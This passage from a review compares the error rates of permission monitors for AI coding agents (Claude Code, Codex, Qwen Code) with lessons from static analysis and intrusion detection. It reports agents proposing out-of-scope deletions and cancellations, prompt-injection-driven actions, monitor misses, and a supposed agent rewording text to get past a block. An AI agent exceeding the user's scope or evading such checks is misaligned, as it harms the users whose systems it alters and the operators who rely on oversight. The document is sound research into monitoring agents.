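OpenAI used synthetic cases to test how often its reviewer missed actions it should have denied. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal. It also denied 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), counting only those that ran an attacker's code or sent data out. That figure falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to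 block. The reviewer scored 96.1 per cent on a third test, in which a whole run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one action in it.

These results can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, which caught 83 per cent of the 52 real actions. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### Tests on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code on requests that make the user's goal clear but leave the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about operations work, each asking the agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up branches or artifacts (files that builds and experiments leave behind).

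The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Code let through 81.0 per cent of those it should have stopped. This was partly because 36.8 per cent of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. (The lead author, Shimeng Yang, is not the Yang who built AgentTrust.) According to the paper, Ji and colleagues had used labels from a language model. Yang and colleagues instead used an answer key that lists what the agent may change in each task. They counted an action as authorised if all its targets were on the list,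 and as out of scope otherwise.

| Product | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19 of 52 (37%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Codex | 12 of 116 (10%) | 6 of 84 (7%) |
| Qwen Code | 15 of 49 (31%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. So on these tasks, a block gave an operator little or no information about whether the action was authorised.

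### How 0.4 and 37 per cent can both be right

Much of the gap between Anthropic's figure and the later one probably comes from the choice of tasks. Most calls in a coding session raise no serious question of permission, whereas every AmPermBench task involves deleting, cancelling or restarting something. If harmless actions of this kind made up about 1.1 per cent of harmless calls in ordinary work, and the classifier blocked 37 per cent of them and no other harmless calls, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.4 per cent.

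Yang and colleagues also ran the products on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a test of resistance to prompt injection. Claude Code blocked about 12 per cent of authorised actions, Codex 0.7 per cent and Qwen Code 13 per cent. The rates were much lower than on the operations tasks, so the type of task matters, but Claude Code's rate was still about thirty times Anthropic's figure.

False-positive counts also depend on which actions are labeled harmless. One AmPermBench request is to delete old experiment artifacts in a range of tickets, without specifying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own. If the agent proposes a batch that happens to contain only the user's artifacts, blocking it counts as a false positive, even though Anthropic tells the classifier to be wary of batch deletions that the user described loosely. In some of the 19 false blocks, the classifier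 may therefore have been applying a cautious policy as intended. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of its 10,000 calls were harmless.

Missing information explains most of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. A monitor, or a person with the same information, could only have guessed at such a rule.

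The denominators differ as well. For Codex, denials were 0.07 per cent of all actions and about 1 per cent of reviewed actions in OpenAI's snapshot, while false blocks were 10 per cent of authorised actions in the operations tasks. Yang and colleagues also made Codex seek approval for commands that change something inside the sandbox, which normally run without review. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's 10,000 calls include the searches and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among calls the classifier reviewed is above 0.4 per cent.

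Anthropic's March figures came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the November study used the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as the checker, so an older model can't explain the gap. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for everyday coding, though it comes from the company's own employees. Operators who give an agent vague instructions to clean up shared systems are likely to see far more false blocks.

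### What changes when the user states the limits

Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change. For one cleanup task, the sentence permitted deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the component `auth`. They resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's monitor, with and without the sentence. The figures are percentages.

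| Product | Misses without it | Misses with it | False blocks without it | False blocks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Both errors fell for all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance (*p* = 0.057). Changing a threshold or adding a rule usually reduces one error but increases the other, as the tests of firewalls and of CARE showed. Here both could fall because the monitor had better information.

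Giving the models more facts about the targets didn't have the same effect as adding the sentence. Yang and colleagues tested nine models in ten settings using the same procedure. Without the sentence, the models missed 58 per cent of out-of-scope actions. They missed 62 per cent when they also had the output of earlier commands, and 59 per cent when they had both that output and details such as each target's owner. Information about ownership doesn't help if nothing limits the job to the user's own files. With the sentence, the models missed 9 per cent, which fell to 2 per cent with the output and 1 per cent with both the output and the details.

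To judge whether an agent may cancel a job by its number, a monitor needs both a rule about ownership and the earlier outputs. The command contains only the number, so the monitor can't apply the rule unless it can find out who owns the job. With the rule alone, the models missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope cancellations. Adding the earlier outputs, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive, cut this to 4 per cent.

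The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget conditions or get them wrong, and the study didn't test that. The choice of model still mattered, since GPT-5.6 Luna, in the common procedure, blocked 38 per cent of authorised actions with the sentence and 37 per cent without it. The sentence also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so the monitors had none to catch.

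An ordinary rule could enforce limits this precise without a model, by looking up each artifact's environment, owner and component. A language model would still be useful for turning the user's request into these limits, or for noticing that one is missing and asking about it.

### Models and rules on the same commands

In the CARE comparison, most model-based checks flagged more harmless commands than the rule-based ones did. The models were given only the command, so they could not use their main advantage, considering context.

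The way a designer combines rules with a language model also affects error rates. In the first version of AgentTrust, Yang found that asking a model about every action raised false positives from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent and lowered overall accuracy. The second version uses the model's judgment only when its confidence is high. On the set of 630 actions, this cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent and left false positives at 2.1 per cent.

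*Parallax* reports that 18 of 50 legitimate actions were blocked in the strictest setting. These blocks came from a trained classifier and a language model, while the written rules blocked none of the 50 in either setting. Some of the language model's blocks might not recur on another run, because its verdicts varied. In the November study, the same 24 out-of-scope actions by Claude Code produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. A text rule gives the same answer every time, so a developer can reproduce a false positive and check that a repair worked, whereas one successful retry with a model is weak evidence that it did.

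Models can also make the mistakes that word-matching rules make. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, analysed the errors of AGrail, a monitor that stores safety checks and retrieves the relevant ones for each new action. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The test had 236 steps by an agent on a Linux system, 158 of them harmless, and the false positives fell into overlapping groups:

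| What the harmless step involved | False positives |
|---|---|
| Reading logs or error messages | 15 |
| Listing or counting files, with commands such as `find`, `ls` and `wc` | 15 |
| Deleting files that the task said to delete | 13 |
| Words that suggest administrator rights, such as `sudo` or `/root` | 6 |
| A refusal, or a step that did nothing harmful in a malicious task | 3 |

Luo and colleagues attribute these errors to the stored checks, many of which concerned broad dangers such as `rm`, logs and permissions. A command that only counted files could resemble one of these checks. The error is similar to a rule matching `DELETE` in a search for past deletions, but a developer can't fix it by editing one pattern.

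The accuracy and F1 that Luo and colleagues report for AGrail on these steps imply about 22 false positives, or 14 per cent of the harmless steps, and about 13 misses. Their analysis describes only two misses, so it probably overstates the share of errors that are false positives. They were also promoting a rival method, although Luo had led the work on AGrail too. Results for GPT-4o may not apply to current models.

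### Whether the model's reasons are true

Phantom reported `docker compose down` for a command that only wrote a note, because its rule had a fixed label. A language model writes a new reason for each command, so it should be able to avoid that error. The evidence that it does is limited, but Anthropic's review of the classifier's misses is encouraging. In most of them, the classifier correctly identified the force push, deletion or infrastructure change but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission for a force push.

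A true description paired with a wrong judgement about consent is roughly the opposite of the Phantom error, and an operator can't catch it by checking the description against the command. Anthropic gives no count of these errors, which involved commands the classifier allowed. The review doesn't show whether the classifier's reasons for blocking harmless commands were true.

Codex's records contain a similar error. Its reviewer rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions received a low rating for authorisation. The reviewer blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In a keyword search, Yang and colleagues found that 15 of the 16 rationales for these approvals described the action as reversible, limited or small. Those descriptions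 may well have been true. The reviewer approved the actions despite rating their authorisation low, so the fix is to tell it which rating should prevail.

Anthropic, Trębacz and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all measure whether the decisions were right, but none of them reports what share of the explanations were true. That share could differ a lot from the accuracy of the decisions. It is also harder to measure for a model than for a list of rules. One person could read every message that Phantom can produce, but a model has no fixed list of explanations, so a tester has to keep sampling them. The tester also needs complete records. In another Codex run, the full rationale was missing for 10 of 17 misses, and Yang and colleagues couldn't determine their cause.

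Giving the model evidence of a command's effects could make its descriptions more reliable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In one case, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a requested database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The damage wasn't visible in the text of either command, and Claude Code's auto mode had allowed both.

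The new system blocked both, and the agent used its reasons to find a safe way to finish each task. These are two chosen examples, so they don't give an error rate. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, and the typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the evidence. A rule-based filter could use these reports too, for instance by blocking any command that drops a table the user didn't mention.

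### Blocks with no judgement behind them

A model-based monitor sometimes blocks a command without judging it. Claude Code, for example, blocks an action when its monitor returns no verdict. To test whether a stronger model would help, Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded requests to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, so the drop in misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 does not show that it judges commands better.

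In the AgentDojo tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions. A tester who counted only misses would have concluded that the stronger model was much better at recognising unauthorised actions, although the second stage had produced no verdict on any of them. A message calling the blocked actions unauthorised would have been false for all 134 authorised ones and true only by luck for those that were out of scope.

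The researchers chose the combination of model and settings for this experiment, so it doesn't show that Claude Code's users met the same problem. The researchers also tried renaming one field of the request, which suggests that the refusals were related to the request's format. Still, the failure resembles that of the hook that blocks every command because somebody deleted its rule file.

Codex may already tell the agent about some failures of this kind. According to Navigara's automatically generated summary of changes to the code, when a review ends without an assessment, Codex gives the error message from the failed review as the reason for the denial.

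### The Codex update of July 2026

A developer can change a monitor's behaviour everywhere it runs by editing its instructions. According to the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), Codex 0.144.0 gave the Auto-review agent new instructions, and it began to block ordinary work. It reportedly treated `git push` to a private repository as data theft and routine package publishing as a supply-chain attack. OpenAI restored the old instructions in July 2026 with version 0.144.2, four days after releasing 0.144.0.

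The rollback is well supported. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the release date of 9 July. The blog post quotes OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which says that the company had restored the earlier reviewer policy, request format and tool behaviour after "a prompting regression". But the quoted note doesn't mention false blocks. The blog post is the only source for the examples of them, and the user reports it lists are about a different OpenAI check, which looks for signs of hacking in the conversation. The false blocks are plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has published a count.

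If the account is accurate, the reviewer also misstated its reasons. A push to the user's own private repository does send data to another machine, but it isn't theft. The same words would fairly describe a push to a stranger's public repository, so the error is hard to detect without knowing who owns the destination. Anthropic began supplying that fact, among others, to its classifier that summer.

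Tests could catch a failure as broad as this one, even though, as the blog post correctly argues, no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions are an improvement. Before each release, OpenAI could run the reviewer on a fixed set of harmless commands, including pushes to private repositories and routine package releases. It would have to test each command several times, because the verdicts vary, and read the rationales as well as count the blocks.

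## What static analysis shows about ignored warnings

Static analysis means inspecting a program's code for faults without running it. A static analyser might warn that a line divides by a variable that could be zero, or that a function uses memory the program has already released. Like a command filter, it predicts from text what software would do, and its warnings help only if a busy person believes them. Programmers have used static analysers for decades, so the record of how people respond to them is much longer than the record for filters. It includes cases missing from the bug reports about filters, in which people dismissed correct warnings because they misunderstood them.

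In static analysis, "false-positive rate" usually means the share of warnings that are wrong, rather than the share of correct code that the tool flags. An analyser with a 30 per cent false-positive rate in this sense has a precision of 70 per cent.

### Correct warnings that customers rejected

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling Coverity, an analyser that about 700 customers had licensed by the end of 2009. Before a sale, the company ran the tool on the customer's code and presented the results at a meeting soon afterwards, so its staff saw how programmers reacted.

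Some programmers were mistaken. One, shown a write past the end of an array, replied that the C standard allows writing one element past the end. The standard lets a program hold the address of that position, but not write to it. Another defended code that used memory after releasing it, arguing that the program hadn't allocated any new memory in between.

Programmers commonly called a report false when they didn't understand it, instead of looking into it. Bessey and colleagues concluded that errors are often harder to explain than to find. For many years they left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because many users couldn't follow the explanations. Coverity therefore missed bugs it could have found.

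They also report that when more than 30 per cent of the warnings were wrong, people could easily start to ignore the tool. They then became more likely to label complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep wrong warnings under 20 per cent in its established checks. Early mistakes did the most harm, and if the first three or so warnings were wrong, people tended to dismiss the whole tool.

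These are rules of thumb from one company, unsupported by published counts, but command filters could easily fail to meet them. If harmful commands are as rare as in the earlier calculations, more than half of the commands that CARE or Anthropic's classifier blocks would be harmless. Both block only a small share of harmless commands, but the person who reads the messages sees only blocked commands.

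### What developers complain about

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools. Fourteen complained about the output, including the number of false positives and the way the tools presented results. Nineteen felt that many tools didn't give enough information to judge what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it, though ten also had something good to say about how understandable the results were. The researchers recruited participants through their industry contacts and didn't check whether the warnings those developers ignored were correct.

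One developer was reluctant to turn off a type of warning because he might forget to turn it back on. An operator who saves an allow rule to get rid of one prompt might likewise forget to remove the rule. A filter could reduce this risk by offering exceptions that expire at the end of the session.

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016), Christakis and Bird invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. Each could rank up to five complaints, with first place counting as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The top three, in order, were unwanted checks that run by default, bad warning messages and too many false positives. In a command filter, these would roughly correspond to an overbroad policy, a poor explanation and a misreading.

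Missed bugs came near the bottom of the list. But when the surveyed developers had to choose, they split almost evenly: 49.3 per cent preferred fewer false positives even if that meant missing some real issues, and 50.7 per cent preferred the opposite. The results probably differ because developers see every false warning but don't see a missed bug until it causes trouble. A team that adjusted a command filter only in response to complaints would therefore tend to make it miss more commands it should block.

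Only 24 per cent of the developers said they would accept a tool if 20 per cent of its warnings were wrong, but what people say they would tolerate may differ from what they do. Just 9 per cent had stopped using analysers, and the main reasons they gave were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and the lack of a suitable tool. False positives weren't among these main reasons, although Christakis and Bird conclude that high false-positive rates lead to disuse. Many more developers, 46 per cent, kept the tool and used some means of suppressing warnings.

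### Google's effective false positives

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action. It doesn't matter whether the warning was correct. This is a sensible measure for a team that wants to get bugs fixed, but it combines failures that need different repairs:

| What happened | Was the warning correct? | Effective false positive? | Likely repair |
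|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misread sound code, and the developer ignored the warning | no | yes | correct the rule |
| The developer didn't understand the warning and ignored it | yes | yes | rewrite the message |
| The developer understood the warning but thought the fault too minor to fix | yes | yes | drop or narrow the check |
| The tool misread sound code, but the developer accepted the suggested change | no | no | none needed |

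Google gives an example of the last case. A Java check flags calls to `contains` on a table of keys and values, because `contains` searches the values and programmers often mean to search the keys. A programmer who did mean to search the values can still make the code clearer by writing `containsValue`.

The rate of effective false positives also depends on what counts as acting on a warning. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. If only a fix counts, 84 per cent of the warnings were effective false positives, but the figure falls to 56 per cent if filing a bug report is enough. Neither figure measures how often FindBugs was wrong, because many of the warnings concerned real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

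In daily use, Google measures clicks. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe the platform that shows warnings during code review, when a colleague checks a proposed change. The platform has buttons to reject a warning, ask for a fix or apply one:

not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks ÷ ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks)

An analyser with a rate of 10 per cent or more goes on probation. On an average day, Google's platform produced about 93,000 warnings, which drew 716 "please fix" clicks and 48 "not useful" clicks. Most of the warnings concerned unchanged lines, so reviewers didn't see them by default, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone looked at. The rate therefore omits warnings that developers ignored without clicking, which are effective false positives by definition.

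The share of prompts that operators approve is the obvious equivalent for a command filter, but it would be a dangerous measure of false positives. In the earlier example of a quoted force push followed by `rm -rf ~/project`, an operator who approves the command because the stated reason is false loses the project, and the measure counts the approval as a false positive. After enough approvals, the maintainer might relax the rule.

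A count of effective false positives can also hide real false positives. If Phantom's agent reworded its journal to get past a false block, the rewording would count as an action, so the block would count as useful.

### Separating a wrong verdict from a poor explanation

In one well-documented case at Google, changing only the wording solved the problem. In 2014, Google introduced a check for calls that pass too many values to a function that inserts them into text. The function recognised only the placeholder `%s`. In the made-up call `format("Found %d files", n)`, a developer sees one placeholder and one value, but the function has nowhere to put the value because it doesn't recognise `%d`.

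About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of arguments. The check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`.

This case is the closest one here to the problem of misstated reasons, because developers compared a correct warning with their code, thought it was false and rejected it. The original message was only incomplete, and a false one might be even easier to reject. But *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* doesn't report how many developers understood the warning and fixed their code, so we can't tell how often this happens.

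For another analyser, Sadowski and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the bug reports filed against it came from misinterpreting the message. The team resolved them by changing the text or linking to more documentation. The figure covers only bug reports about one analyser, and the share of all its warnings that people misunderstood could be much smaller. In *A Cross-Tool Study on Program Analysis Tool Notification Communication*, Johnson, Pandita and colleagues (2016) identified 12 kinds of communication problem in such messages. Many of them affected several tools and both novice and experienced developers.

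A command filter could collect better evidence by letting operators object to a prompt with either "the command doesn't do this" or "it does, but I allow it". The answers would sometimes be wrong, as the complaints about `%s` were, but the maintainer could use them to decide which messages to examine.

### OpenAI's choice of precision

OpenAI has trained a Codex model to review proposed code changes and comment on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to let it miss some bugs so that more of its comments would be worth reading. They argue that people will bypass a noisy tool, however good it is technically. They want comments that maximise this quantity:

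P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making when the result is above zero, which happens when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should comment only if it is at least 21 per cent likely to be right (15/70). For a command filter, suppose that a harmful deletion would destroy two days' work, or 960 minutes, while checking a prompt takes 1 minute and a false alarm wastes another 5. The threshold falls to 0.6 per cent (6/965), so asking is worthwhile even if only 1 prompt in 160 concerns a harmful deletion. With these invented figures, the same formula justifies far more false alarms about destructive commands than about ordinary bugs.

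However, the calculation treats each prompt separately unless it counts the loss of trust in later prompts as part of the harm from a false alarm. If an operator has approved 159 harmless commands and approves the next one without reading it, that prompt prevents no harm.

In OpenAI's own use, developers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The other 47.3 per cent would be effective false positives by Google's definition. Google's limit is 10 per cent, but Google checks it by counting clicks, which leaves out ignored warnings, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is worse. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80 per cent of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but that figure leaves out people who didn't react.

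They warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. Operators could make the same mistake about a command that runs without a prompt.

### Language models that sort warnings

Other developers use language models to discard false warnings before anyone reads them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this on 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Human reviewers had already found that 328 were false and 105 were real bugs.

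The most accurate method, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis to work out whether the program could reach the reported fault. Depending on the model, it removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false warnings. This reduced the share of warnings that were false from 76 per cent to between 7 and 17 per cent, which would meet Coverity's target. But it also discarded 12 to 25 per cent of the real bugs, or about 13 to 26 of the 105. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier similarly reduces false positives but misses more real problems.

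In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of warnings that they had labelled by hand and the models hadn't seen in training. The best F1 for identifying false warnings ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. Having models debate, or taking the most common of several answers, usually didn't help.

Deshapriya and colleagues also show why some earlier results look better than they are. A method called LLM4FPM scored an F1 of 98.92 per cent at identifying real bugs on a public test set. About 85 per cent of the warnings in that set were real, so keeping every warning would have scored about 92 per cent. In a check on real projects, experts judged 43 of 50 warnings false and couldn't decide about the other 7. The sample contained no confirmed bugs, so the check couldn't show whether the method would discard real ones.

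A language model can also explain its verdict, which might help when people misunderstand a warning. Du and colleagues believe the explanations significantly help reviewers, but they measured accuracy, time and cost, not whether the explanations were true or understood. Deshapriya and colleagues had their models give a reason for each verdict but scored only the verdicts. The accuracy of the reasons remains unmeasured, as it does for the monitors for agents' commands.

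### Where the comparison with command filters fails

A developer can leave a warning about code until later, but a blocked command halts the agent's work. Google similarly allows up to 10 per cent effective false positives for checks in code review, but none for checks that break the build, the step that turns code into a runnable program. This suggests that a filter that blocks commands should meet a stricter standard than one that only warns.

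Google can leave out a check that isn't accurate enough, because tests and reviewers may still catch the bug and the company can easily replace faulty server software. There is no similar chance to fix the mistake after `rm -rf` deletes the only copy of a project. False positives and misses can both do more damage in a command filter than in Google's code checks, so thresholds such as 10 or 30 per cent don't carry over.

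Operators also have less time than people who review static analysis warnings. At Tencent, a reviewer spends about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second reviewer checks those the first marks as false positives. Hardly any operator would spend that long on a permission prompt. Coverity's customers misunderstood warnings about their own code even with an engineer there to explain them, so operators who read a filter's reason may well misunderstand it more often. Some may not read it at all.

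Tencent's experience also suggests that people don't always abandon a tool whose warnings are usually false. The company's analyser scans every code change before it is merged into the shared code. Du and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of its warnings are false, including those they had to leave out of the test, yet developers still review every one because the company's process requires it. The account of that process comes from interviews with only five employees and doesn't show how carefully people review the warnings. Still, whether people lose trust in a tool when more than 30 per cent of its warnings are false, as they did with Coverity, may depend on whether they are free to ignore it.

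Ignoring a filter's prompt is safer than ignoring a correct static analysis warning, because the command doesn't run, whereas the bug stays in the code. But the agent can't continue until the operator answers, and the quickest way to get it moving is to approve the command. When the filter blocks a command outright, the message is usually read by the agent rather than the operator, and studies of human programmers can't show how a language model responds to a confusing or false reason.

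## What intrusion detection shows about rare threats and alert fatigue

An intrusion detection system searches records of network traffic or computer activity for signs of an attack and raises an alert when it finds one. Many use written patterns, as rule-based command filters do. The people who read the alerts usually work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems. Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. People who handle many false alerts may pay less attention to the next one, which researchers call alert fatigue. The arithmetic of rare threats applies unchanged to command filters, but the evidence about fatigue is harder to apply to them.

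### Axelsson's base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which here is the share of people who have the disease.

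Bayes' theorem gives the general result. For a command filter, with the vertical bar meaning "given that", it is:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) ÷ [P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(flagged | harmless)]

The left side is the filter's precision. When harmful commands are rare, P(harmless) is close to 1, so the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the share of harmful commands caught does.

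Axelsson assumed a small site with 100,000 events and 2 intrusions a day, and acknowledged that these base rates were subjective. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66 per cent of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 harmless event in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

### The calculation for a command filter

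Suppose agents propose 100,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8 per cent of its alerts are true. The table varies one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Harmful commands per 100,000 | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
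|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If harmful commands were ten times as common, the same filter's precision would rise from 8 to 48 per cent. Catching every harmful command would barely change its precision. If agents become better behaved, a larger share of the filter's alerts will therefore be false.

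Coverity's staff found that programmers tended to dismiss the tool if the first three or so warnings were wrong. If alerts are independent, the chance that the first three are all false is about 77 per cent at a precision of 8 per cent, and about 14 per cent at a precision of 48 per cent.

Even the noisy filter is useful. Among the commands it doesn't flag, about 1 in 9,900 is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall.

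Nobody has reliably measured how often agents propose harmful commands in ordinary work. Anthropic reported 52 real cases of overreach but not the number of commands they were drawn from, and OpenAI reported denials, some of which may have been mistaken. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In the study of vague cleanup requests, 40 per cent of the actions that three coding agents proposed were out of scope, but that share fell to zero when the requests stated the limits. An operator can't use either result as a base rate, so a filter's precision could be anywhere in the table's range or outside it.

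### Where false reasons enter the calculation

The Bayesian calculation counts an alert as true if the command is harmful, even if the message gives the wrong reason. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted a related gap in an earlier version of the argument. A detector may respond to one kind of intrusion with an alarm meant for another, and a calculation that only distinguishes intrusion from no intrusion doesn't count this as an error.

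An operator can use the same method to decide what to infer from a false reason. Suppose that 500 of the 999 false alerts and 9 of the 90 true ones misdescribe the command. An alert that misdescribes the command then has a 1.8 per cent chance of being true (9/509), compared with 14 per cent (81/580) for one that describes it accurately. The operator is right to treat a misdescription as evidence that the command is harmless, but approving every such command would let through 9 of the 90 harmful commands that the filter caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those 9 would do, and on the actual shares of false and true alerts that misdescribe the command, which nobody has measured.

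### Faulty alarms and permitted activity

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate, not a measured rate. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and most participants were in the UK.

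The interviews showed that "false positive" covered two things. Analysts used "false alarm" for an alarm with no real security event behind it, and "benign trigger" for one that correctly detects something the organisation permits, such as an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older software needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most apparent false positives are benign triggers. This may help explain why practitioners in an earlier interview study didn't consider false positives a major problem.

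The distinction is close to the one between a misread command and an overbroad policy. If a filter reports a force push when the agent only printed a sentence about one, the alarm is faulty. An alarm about a force push that the agent ran at the user's request is accurate, but the activity is permitted.

One interviewee described a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, because `DROP TABLE` is the SQL command that deletes a table. The alarm's description was false, since nobody had injected any SQL. The case still resembles a benign trigger, because the text matched the pattern and selling furniture is permitted. But if matching the pattern's text were enough to make an alarm a benign trigger, nearly every false positive from a text rule would qualify, and the term would no longer separate true descriptions from false ones.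 The analyst couldn't turn the rule off, because it also caught real attacks.

### What the alert logs contain

Interviews can't establish how common each type is. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted them in the logs of a US supercomputing centre. (Limin Yang, the lead author, is neither of the Yangs mentioned earlier.) They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

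| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The first row measures precision if only successful attacks count as true positives. It is far below the 2 per cent at which Axelsson expected everyone to stop caring. However, only three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. Counting attacks instead of alerts would give a different result. Similarly, a command filter's precision would change if one misbehaving agent tried a hundred variants of the same deletion.

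The benign triggers include 2.55 million reports that the monitoring software had failed to log something, which aren't what the analysts meant by alarms about permitted activity. Without these reports, benign triggers make up about 31 per cent of the alerts. That is still more than the whole unknown category, which would contain any faulty alarms. This supports the analysts' view for one centre, provided the researchers sorted the other categories correctly.

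Sorting them was difficult because people often don't record what they have permitted. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a security team member had set up for testing and not documented. The network alerts also missed some real attacks. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, 4 triggered no network alerts, and account owners or other sources reported them.

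In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) found that a small minority of intrusion detection rules produced most of the unnecessary work, while about 80 per cent of the rules that fired did so less than once a day on average. They compared about 30 million alerts from pattern rules with the 42 incidents that a commercial centre reported for two customers over 390 days. Some of the alerts came from rules that the centre had already suppressed, so its analysts didn't face all of them.

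Rules that looked for something associated with malicious behaviour created significantly more work than rules that looked for the behaviour itself. One such rule flagged any outgoing web request that carried the default name of a common programming library, because some malware uses that library, but many harmless programs use it too. Rules written broadly to catch more variants of an attack also created more work. Maintainers of command filters therefore have a reason to count false positives by rule, since fixing or narrowing a handful of patterns might remove most of them.

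### How to tell whether people are tired of alerts

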